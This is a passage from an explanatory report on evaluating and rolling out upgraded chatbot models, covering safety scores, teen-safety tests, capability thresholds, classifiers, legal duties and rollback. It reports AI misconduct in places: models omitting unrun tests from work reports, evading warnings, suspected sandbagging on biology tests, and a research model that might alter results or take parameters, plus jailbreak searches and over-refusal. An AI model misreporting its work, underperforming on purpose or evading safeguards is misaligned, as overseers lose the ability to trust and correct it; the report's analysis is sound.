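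OpenAI fills these tests with difficult cases, so the results are not failure rates among ordinary teenagers. Suppose one in every 500 conversations that teenagers have with Luna were as difficult as the sexual content cases, and the model never failed in the others. The August model would then fail in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations and the October model in about 19. The real share of such difficult conversations is unknown, and the sixfold increase might not hold for easier conversations.

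OpenAI gave three explanations for the October results: the test was oversensitive, the cases were deliberately hard, and the scores left out a separate classifier that protects users in ChatGPT. The last two help explain why the failure rates were high but not why they rose, because the August models also faced hard cases without the safeguards around them. If a classifier stopped 90 per cent of the bad answers from each Luna model, 0.16 per cent of test cases would still have failed in August and 0.96 per cent in October, again six times as many.

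An oversensitive test could explain part of the rise if GPT-6 Sol more often wrote harmless answers that the grader wrongly marks as failures. A warmer tone might have that effect in a test of emotional reliance. To find out, people would have to read a sample of both models' failures without knowing which model wrote each one. If half of GPT-6 Sol's failures were grading errors and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's were, the real failure rate would still have risen from 7.9 to 11.5 per cent.

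### An outside test of ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI's under-18 scores are for the model without the surrounding safeguards. In early October, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published a test of the complete product. The institute used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after 18 August, when OpenAI introduced a version called ChatGPT for Teens.

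The institute's prompts included 390 about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the share of answers to those prompts that included a hotline number fell from 33 to 23 per cent. The share that recommended a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent.

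With 201 prompts, a fall from 33 to 23 per cent is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI had changed the underlying model on 6 August, 12 days before it introduced the teen version, and it revised its rules for teenagers when it launched that version. A comparison of the whole product before and after can't separate the effects of these changes.

The failure rate depends on how the institute scored the answers. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the institute also found ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. An answer that tells a teenager to see a doctor can count as a referral without giving a hotline number, so counting missed referrals gives a very different failure rate from counting missing hotline numbers. OpenAI's score instead measures whether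 an answer breaks the company's policy. An operator should decide before testing which kinds of help an answer must contain.

The institute also found that more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts produced no alert during conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts start only three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media stood by its findings, saying that only some of its accounts were still within that period.

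Accounts registered to adults didn't switch to the teenage version in repeated tests, even when testers wrote that they were 13, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. An under-18 score therefore doesn't apply to teenagers using such accounts, because they wouldn't get the stricter answers it measures. The institute receives funding from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it tests, though it describes its evaluations as independent.

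### GPT-6.2 and the refusal boundary

Astra and Sol both lost some jailbreak resistance, which led OpenAI to adjust GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the problem as only partly mitigated. OpenAI found it before release, so an operator has good reason to finish its safety tests before setting a launch date.

For November, OpenAI reported compliance with its safety rules of 91 to 94 per cent, compared with 77 to 80 per cent before, so failures fell by more than half. OpenAI also reported that the new model refused slightly more harmless requests on hard prompts, so some of the safety gain may have come from refusing more readily. If over-refusal really rose only slightly, most of the gain probably came from better judgement about which requests were harmful.

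In the honesty tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". For example, a model might repair a program, find that it can't run the program's tests, and report the repair without saying that the tests weren't run. Every statement in the report could be true, so a grader who checked only for false claims would miss the omission.

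Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that the earlier September versions of Sol and Luna made fewer misleading claims about programming work than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI chose some of the tasks because they tend to provoke dishonesty, and it ran the test at maximum effort, so the results don't show how often GPT-6 misreports its work when it gives quick answers in ordinary chat.

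GPT-6.1 Sol then did much better than GPT-6 Sol at respecting limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that attempts to get round warnings fell from 64.4 to 23.5 per cent of test cases, and failures in a safety test of computer use fell from 17.4 to 4.3 per cent. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse at respecting limits, so two models with the same version number had again changed in opposite directions.

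### Comparing one card with the next

OpenAI warns against tracking a safety score over several upgrades by taking figures from different cards, because its policies, graders and test cases change. For each card, it tests some earlier models again so that readers can compare the models within that card.

The tests have changed a lot in a short time. OpenAI introduced its current disallowed content test because models had almost solved the previous one. The August card has a section called "Disallowed Content", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, uses the heading "Safe Completions". The October card also adds the MentalHealthBench test and a group of tests of whether models obey restrictions and deal honestly with users.

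Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports figures that OpenAI gave in October for long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said newer models followed its policies in about 99 per cent of answers, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. No model in the August card scored 86 per cent on the card's similar test. The October comparison may use different conversations, a different grader or another version of the old model, so subtracting the August scores from 99 per cent would be misleading.

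Published scores can also be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had set up the original test incorrectly. It had also changed some of its honesty and obedience tests, so it ran Astra on the new versions to allow a fair comparison with GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Someone who compared the original card with the later results would have been comparing scores from different tests.

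Small categories also make the scores imprecise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in each category, but readers can sometimes estimate it from the scores. The August extremism scores of 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906 match 50, 49 and 48 safe answers out of 53. If the test did have 53 conversations, Sol failed five of them, and its true failure rate on such cases could be from about 4 to 20 per cent. Its fall from the June model's score would be a difference of two conversations.

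Because the test consists of known failures, the new model starts with an advantage and should score higher. A lower score is therefore more worrying than its size alone suggests. The advantage shrinks as the test ages, because later models may have learned from the same failures.

### Who does the testing

OpenAI designs most of these tests, runs them, and decides whether the results are good enough for release. After GPT-5.2's image tests, it reread the self-harm failures, found grading errors, and concluded that the model met its standard. Rereading only the failures can make a model look safer than it is, because the grader may also have passed some bad answers. A fair check would include a sample of the answers that passed.

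Human reviewers sometimes find less improvement than automatic grading shows. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's results for the October 2025 update. In automatic grading, compliance rose from 27 to 92 per cent on psychosis, from 77 to 91 per cent on suicide and from 50 to 97 per cent on emotional dependence, so failures fell by 61 to 94 per cent. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39 to 52 per cent fewer problems than with GPT-4o. The two comparisons may use different baselines, so the gap doesn't prove that the automatic grader scored the answers too highly, but it is a good reason to have clinicians check a sample.

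Developers can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The tests covered jailbreaks, invented facts, conflicting instructions and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal. Outside testing gives a developer less control over which results become public. But these models were already in use, so the tests couldn't have stopped a bad upgrade before it reached users.

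Companies also differ in how they report changes between versions. Anthropic's system cards usually give the rate of safe answers to harmful requests and the rate of refusals of harmless ones, along with the same rates for earlier Claude models. This makes it easier to see whether a safer model is simply refusing more. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-5.6 card also finds that Anthropic's cards include many things that OpenAI's leave out.

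Google's model cards for Gemini have often given safety results as a change in percentage points from the previous model. This makes a loss easy to spot but leaves out the starting score. Luna's score for sexual content fell by 8 points from 98.4 per cent, which made failures six times as common. The same fall from 58.4 per cent would have made them only 1.2 times as common. An operator needs both scores and the number of test cases to judge how serious a loss is.

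## Risk thresholds, safeguards and legal duties

A model may treat ordinary users well and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assess these dangerous abilities separately from how the model treats ordinary users. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. If an upgrade takes an assistant across a threshold, the assistant needs stronger safeguards. Even if it doesn't, the old safeguards may work less well with the new model.

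### How OpenAI rates a model

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three kinds of ability. The version of April 2025 defines two levels for each:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
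| **AI self-improvement** | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, because the model could cause harm or be stolen before release. For self-improvement, the High level mainly requires better security against theft. OpenAI's staff run the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

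A risk rating does not depend on a single score. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared biology results with "indicative thresholds", most of them based on expert performance or advice. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0 per cent on 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, above the threshold of 36.4 per cent. On another test it scored 43.5 per cent, below the threshold of 54 per cent. It also missed the threshold for predicting which altered virus shells would package properly, and did no better than GPT-5.5 on that test. OpenAI took the cautious reading of these mixed results and treated the model as High.

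Refusals complicate these tests, because a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it correctly. So OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. This adjustment raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 65 to 83.8 per cent, above the experts' mark of 80. Without it, better refusal training could make a model appear less capable than its predecessor.

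To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and let it pursue many lines of research in parallel. Sol worked for days at a time, found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control over how a program ran, but it didn't turn any of the flaws into a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue further.

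OpenAI then applied Sol's result to the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, because they had done worse on simpler hacking exercises. This is one of the few cases where a safety result can reasonably carry over, because if the strongest model in a family can't do something dangerous, the weaker ones probably can't either. But the argument needs evidence for each subject, since overall strength is only a rough guide. Terra outscored Sol on the multiple-choice biology questions when refusals counted as correct, although with 60 questions the difference may have been chance.

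### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 was below Critical told it little about the next flagship, which crossed the threshold eight weeks later.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | 9 July | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | High |
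| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Critical | Below High |

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rated both the GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6.2 models High.

In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and it tightened its controls on the model before settling the rating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the measures: isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encryption of the model's parameters, and monitoring for risky actions. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. The April 2025 framework went further and called for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security.

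At launch, OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model widely but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities. It planned to give access to these first to a group of testers, then to defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

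GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, shows why OpenAI separates the two kinds of access. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High rather than Critical. OpenAI gave the new model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attack testing. The same findings help maintainers repair Linux and criminals attack it, so the main protection is controlling who gets them.

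GPT-6.2 Astra then became the first model that OpenAI released at High for self-improvement, according to the card's text quoted on thezvi and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's tests included finding the causes of failed experiments in its own research, writing faster code for its chips and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 card describes a score for the training test that runs from 0 (no time saved) to 1 (training takes no time), and gives the best human result as about 0.72. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on this test huge, but thinks the tests need to be combined with experience of using the model in daily research.

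The dangers OpenAI considers at this level affect its own laboratories more than its chat users. A model doing research could alter test results, produce bad training data or give misleading accounts of experiments, and the damage might appear only in later models. It might also obtain passwords or copies of model parameters. OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring of the model's behaviour and isolating internal training and testing more tightly.

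Press accounts differ on the GPT-6.2 that subscribers use in ordinary chat. Geekweek quotes OpenAI as rating the 23 November version Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Outside the quotation, it adds that the model also reaches High for self-improvement, which is probably a mistake. The chat version is a tuned GPT-6.2 Sol, as KultureGeek also reports. OpenAI placed Sol below High for self-improvement, and tuning it for conversation is unlikely to make it better at AI research. Geekweek may have taken the rating from Astra.

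The confirmed ratings matter more to ordinary subscribers, because an update that OpenAI presented as better at photographs and complicated instructions runs on a model rated Critical for hacking ability. Geekweek reports that the model's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse correspond to those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

The biology evidence for GPT-6.2 is less clear. The model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly higher on its tests for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, found some gains and some losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). That would explain the pattern, but it could also arise if models already score near the maximum on these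 tests, because small differences would then be mostly chance. OpenAI gave this second explanation when GPT-5.6 scored below GPT-5.5 on two biology tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy didn't fall when Apollo Research gave it a reason to answer wrongly, but that is weak evidence about a later model that recognises more tests.

### When a change requires a new assessment

All three companies' policies require more work when a model becomes much more capable, but they let each company decide what counts as "much".

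| Policy | What triggers an assessment |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model for release; a smaller update with an unexpectedly large gain; new conditions of use that make the earlier report no longer apply |
| **Anthropic**, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months; added analysis on releasing a model significantly more capable than those in the last report |
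| **Google**, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The first outside release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

Earlier versions set numerical triggers for testing. In 2024 Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. An outsider with the figures could check such a rule, but computation is a poor guide to danger. A developer could make a model much better at hacking with a modest amount of specialised training and stay far below a fourfold increase.

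Rules without numerical thresholds can miss the combined effect of several small updates. Suppose a model completes 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks at its last full assessment, and each of five updates adds 6 percentage points. No update looks significant compared with the previous version, but the fifth brings the total to 50 per cent. A developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that went through a full assessment.

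AI companies' risk levels aren't interchangeable. Google's policy uses "critical capability levels" and requires a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before Google releases a model that reaches one. These levels don't correspond to OpenAI's top level, which is also called "critical". An operator changing suppliers therefore can't assume that two models with similar labels have similar abilities or protections.

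### Refitting the safeguards

After an upgrade, an unchanged classifier can both miss more harmful answers and block more harmless ones. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers about computer security, 1,000 of them harmful, and its operator keeps the same classifier after an upgrade:

| | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 100 (10%) | 4,995 (0.5%) |
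| **New model, same classifier** | 250 (25%) | 14,985 (1.5%) |
| **New model, stricter setting** | 100 (10%) | 39,960 (4%) |
| **New model, retrained classifier** | 100 (10%) | 4,995 (0.5%) |

If the operator measured only missed harm, the stricter setting would look as good as retraining, even though it would block eight times as many harmless answers as before the upgrade. The operator has to measure both error rates again on the new model's answers, and retraining may not restore the old rates as fully as it does here.

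The answers in a random sample of traffic are almost all harmless. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol answers in ChatGPT would break its harassment policy, so finding 100 of them would take a sample of about 1.2 million. Testers therefore also need to produce harmful answers on purpose, for example with a less restricted version of the new model. SecureBio tested the biology abilities of such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters off.

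OpenAI made that estimate before release using a method it calls deployment simulation. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed the last answer from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Another model then labelled the new answers. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real answers. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.2. An operator could run its existing classifier on answers collected this way to see how many it blocks before any user is affected.

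OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. A text filter can at least run on any model's output, but an activation classifier depends on patterns inside one network, so a developer has to refit it completely when the parameters change. OpenAI describes these classifiers as part of Sol and Terra but not Luna, so a company that moved from Luna to Terra could find that answers stopped partway through even though it hadn't changed its own filters.

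Attackers also adapt, so testers need to look for new ways past the refitted safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass safeguards across many different requests.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. They didn't necessarily catch ten times more attackers. If the old safeguards already stopped more than a tenth of the harmful activity, the new ones couldn't stop ten times as much in the same traffic, so much of the increase may have come from borderline or harmless requests. Even the old classifier in the example above blocks more than five harmless answers for each harmful one, because harmless requests are much more common.

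OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter safeguards would hinder legitimate users, such as a programmer asking whether a flaw in her own website is serious. In ChatGPT and Codex, it let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is a sensible compromise when an older or smaller model can give the explanation the user needs. It helps less when the work needs Sol's full ability, and OpenAI directs security professionals who need it to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The weaker model also needs its own protections, because attackers can retry blocked prompts on it too. Luna, the least capable GPT-5.6 model in OpenAI's hacking exercises, still rated High.

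### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

A safety report can leave out part of an upgrade if the developer releases several versions at once. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it describes as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world for many of the tasks that matter most to catastrophic risk, including biological research and coordinating cyberattacks. Mahajan could find no safety tests of Pro and argued that the same thing had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro. According to an edit to the post, the gap goes back to at least o3-pro, released in 2025. Mahajan proposed that an independent team make quick risk assessments of models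 after release.

When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the card for o3 because both used the same underlying model. GPT-5 Pro also shared its parameters with the ordinary reasoning model, so OpenAI treated that model's safety results as a strong proxy in the GPT-5 card and didn't repeat the tests. OpenAI had not explicitly said the same about GPT-5.4 Pro when the dispute began. If it built GPT-5.4 Pro the same way, the shared model is its best defence.

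The defence is stronger for refusals than for dangerous abilities. A model with the same parameters will usually refuse the same kinds of request, although a system that generates several answers and keeps the most useful one could select an occasional answer that should have been a refusal. Extra attempts can make a large difference on hard tasks. If a model finds a working attack in 20 per cent of attempts, eight independent attempts will produce at least one 83 per cent of the time. A system that can recognise the successful attempt would then be much more dangerous than one would infer from the ordinary model's score.

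GPT-5.4 Thinking already had the protections for High capability in cybersecurity, so what was missing there was mainly evidence of whether Pro came near Critical. OpenAI's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol partly addresses the criticism because it used a lot of computation and many parallel lines of research, which is much closer to how a determined attacker would use a Pro setting. A developer that wants one system card to cover every version should run its capability tests on the strongest configuration it sells.

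### What the law requires

Whether a version like GPT-5.4 Pro needs its own report also depends on California law. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

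SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the company decides which modifications are substantial. OpenAI could argue that a Pro setting with unchanged parameters isn't a modified model. A critic could answer that users receive a more capable system. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

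New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of ChatGPT's 2026 upgrades. As amended in 2026, it follows California's law closely, including on reports for new and substantially modified models. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

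The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use pre-training as the main test for a new model. They treat everything the developer does after a large pre-training run, including later post-training, as part of the same model's lifecycle, while a new pre-training run begins a new model. Two releases with different version numbers could therefore be the same model under the guidelines. Outsiders often can't tell, because developers seldom disclose which releases share a pre-training run.

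An update to the same model can still require a new assessment. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and must update the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the reason is a change the developer made, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. This is the clearest of the rules on upgrades because it depends on whether the old safety argument still holds, not on the size of the change.

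### When a company only rents the model

These duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model. A bank that runs its assistant on GPT-6.2 through OpenAI's API doesn't have to publish a frontier safety report in California, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. In the EU, OpenAI must give the bank enough technical information to understand the model's abilities and limits, and must keep that information up to date.

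The bank could take on some of the developer's duties by changing the model itself. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than one 50,000th of the threshold for an original trained with 10²⁵ operations. Rewriting a system prompt or adding a filter involves no training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold.

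A company that rents a model still has duties for the product it builds. The AI Act requires the bank to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. If the bank uses the assistant for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, replacing the underlying model may be a "substantial modification" of the system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank would need a new conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements) if the first one didn't foresee the change and the new model affects compliance. OpenAI's system card could support that assessment, but it wouldn't cover the bank's instructions, data or filters, so the bank would have to test those itself with the new model.

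## Releasing the new model and retiring the old one

Tests before release cover only the conversations that someone thought to write or save. Real users also send other requests, and their follow-up messages depend on the model's answers. Operators therefore often introduce a new model in steps, starting with a run that users don't see, so that they can stop before a fault reaches many people.

### From copied requests to full release

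| Step | Who gets the new model's answers | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unseen run on copied requests** | Nobody | Crashes, delays, cost, unreadable output, answers that filters block | Users' reactions and how conversations develop |
| **Canary release** | A small share of users | Faults in real use, large rises in harm or complaints | Small changes and rare harm |
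| **Randomised comparison** | One of two random groups | The new model's effect on whatever the operator measures | Slow effects and anything not measured |
| **Full release** | Everyone | Rare harm, public reaction | What would have happened with the old model |

In an unseen run, software sends a copy of each request to the new model, but the user sees only the old model's answer. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations is similar, but an unseen run uses current traffic, so it also shows whether the new model can keep up at busy times. The operator has to disconnect the new model from any tool that takes real actions, such as issuing refunds, or a customer could be refunded twice. The run can't show how a whole conversation with the new model would go, because each later message from the user responds to the old model.

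A canary release gives the new model to perhaps 1 per cent of users while the operator watches for trouble. The software should assign the model by user rather than by request, or a conversation could switch models halfway through. It should also choose the users at random, since volunteers and favoured customers are rarely typical.

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in a limited release, which 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* describes as a less straightforward rollout than usual. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July 2026, after the US administration asked for a delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A limited release gives a developer time to fix problems, but it can't replace testing with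 a random sample of ordinary users.

A randomised comparison runs both models at the same time, so a school holiday or a news event affects both groups equally. In early trials, OpenAI found that flattery was less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. On a fixed set of conversations, the flattery score had fallen by 64 per cent. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, although OpenAI produced both results.

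After full release, the operator has no comparison group unless it keeps a small random group of users on the old model. This group is particularly useful for measuring effects that build up over weeks, such as dependence on the chatbot. The operator should move these users to the new model too if it turns out to be clearly safer.

### How many conversations rare harm requires

The harms that matter most may be too rare for a small trial to detect. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says emotional dependence is hard to measure partly because it appears to be rare.

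Suppose a canary produces no harmful conversation among n conversations. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 30,000 shows only that the harmful rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. An assistant with a million conversations a day could still have up to 100 harmful ones daily.

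When the old model already causes some harm, the operator needs to know whether the new one causes more. Suppose the old model causes harm in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the new model doubles that rate. In a canary release of 100,000 conversations, the operator should expect 20 harmful ones instead of 10. Even if the rate hasn't changed, there could easily be 13 by chance, so the operator needs an alarm level that chance seldom reaches. An alarm set at 16 harmful conversations would go off about 5 per cent of the time if the rate were unchanged and about 84 per cent of the time if it had doubled.

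These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. They assume that the operator knows the old rate exactly, detects every case and has conversations that are independent of each other. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails:

| Situation | False alarm if nothing changed | Alarm if harm doubled |
|---|---|---|
| **All three assumptions hold, alarm at 16** | 5% | 84% |
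| **Old rate estimated from another 100,000 conversations** | Under 5% | About 50% |
| **Detector finds half of all cases, alarm lowered to 10** | 3% | 54% |
| **Cases come in groups of four, alarm at 16** | 24% | 74% |

The second row applies to a randomised comparison with 100,000 conversations in each group, because the old model's count then varies by chance too. Harmful conversations could come in groups of four if each affected person had four of them, so testers should count affected people as well as conversations.

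For comparing the two models, a detector that works less well on the new model is worse than one that is equally poor on both. If it finds all of the old model's harmful conversations but only half of the new model's, the measured rate of harm will stay the same even when the true rate has doubled. A classifier trained on the old model's answers could have this problem, so people need to read a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

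The operator can stop at the sixteenth case instead of waiting for all 100,000 conversations. Stopping early doesn't add false alarms, because the count can only rise. On average, the sixteenth case arrives after about 80,000 conversations if harm has doubled, and after about 16,000 if it has risen tenfold.

OpenAI can collect 100,000 conversations quickly, but a company with 2,000 a day would need 50 days, even if it sent all of them to the new model. With a 10 per cent canary, it would need 500 days. A small operator therefore can't rely on a canary to detect rare harm and has to depend more on difficult test conversations and the developer's monitoring.

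### A way back

If the alarm goes off, the operator needs to restore the old assistant. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o when it withdrew the flattering update of April 2025. Restoring a model that is already switched off could take longer, because someone has to find free processors and load the parameters. The operator should therefore keep the old model running, with enough spare capacity to take over all the traffic.

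The old model also needs its own system prompt, settings and filters. Staff may have rewritten the prompt to suit the new model, and a filter retrained on the new model's answers may catch fewer of the old model's bad answers. Operators should store these parts together so that one command restores them all. They should test that command before full release by moving a few users back for an hour, including some in the middle of a conversation. In those conversations, the old model will have to continue from answers and tool requests that the new one wrote, possibly in a format it can't read.

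A company that rents its model may be unable to return to the old one by calling the same name, because the provider can switch that name to a newer snapshot. OpenAI did this with "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

Even specifying a version number may not let a company return to an old model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it announced that it had replaced the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and was automatically redirecting requests for 3.7 to 3.8. A company that tried to return to 3.7 after that date would have received 3.8, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's software instead returns an error when a customer calls a retired model. Redirecting requests keeps the chatbot working, but with a model the company may never have tested. For a bank or a clinic, an error is probably safer, if someone has prepared a fallback.

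Developers also withdraw other things customers would need to return to an old model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for reusable prompts stored on its platform and told customers to move them into their own software. Its hosted evaluation tools, already read-only, were due to shut down on the same day. A customer's fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, and after 6 January 2027 customers can't use OpenAI's self-service platform to train a replacement.

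Restoring the old model doesn't undo what the new one has already done, such as sending an email or giving wrong advice that someone has followed. It also brings back the old model's faults, so it is sometimes safer to keep the new model and switch off one feature.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5's fast model. It removed GPT-4o from the menu at the same time, so users had no period in which to choose between the two. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI emphasised better programming and fewer invented facts at the launch. Many users first noticed the change in manner, and complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built up with GPT-4o.

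*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments from just after the switch. One Japanese user described crying all morning and asked for the option to use the earlier model again. An English-speaking user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. The paper presents these as selected examples, so they don't show how common each complaint was.

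In its trial, OpenAI had found the reduction in flattery it wanted. Some of the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth may have been reacting to the same change. The flattery score couldn't show this, because any fall counted as an improvement. OpenAI might have found out by asking users in the trial whether they wanted the old model back.

The protest included at least one complaint about the quality of GPT-5's work. In a post paraphrased by *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a user who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction reported that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. This user may also have been attached to the old model, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is too sweeping when it interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment and not as a rational judgement about lost ability.

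OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* describes it as the default model for those users again, but a post in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* describes the older models as an option "buried in settings", which seems more likely.

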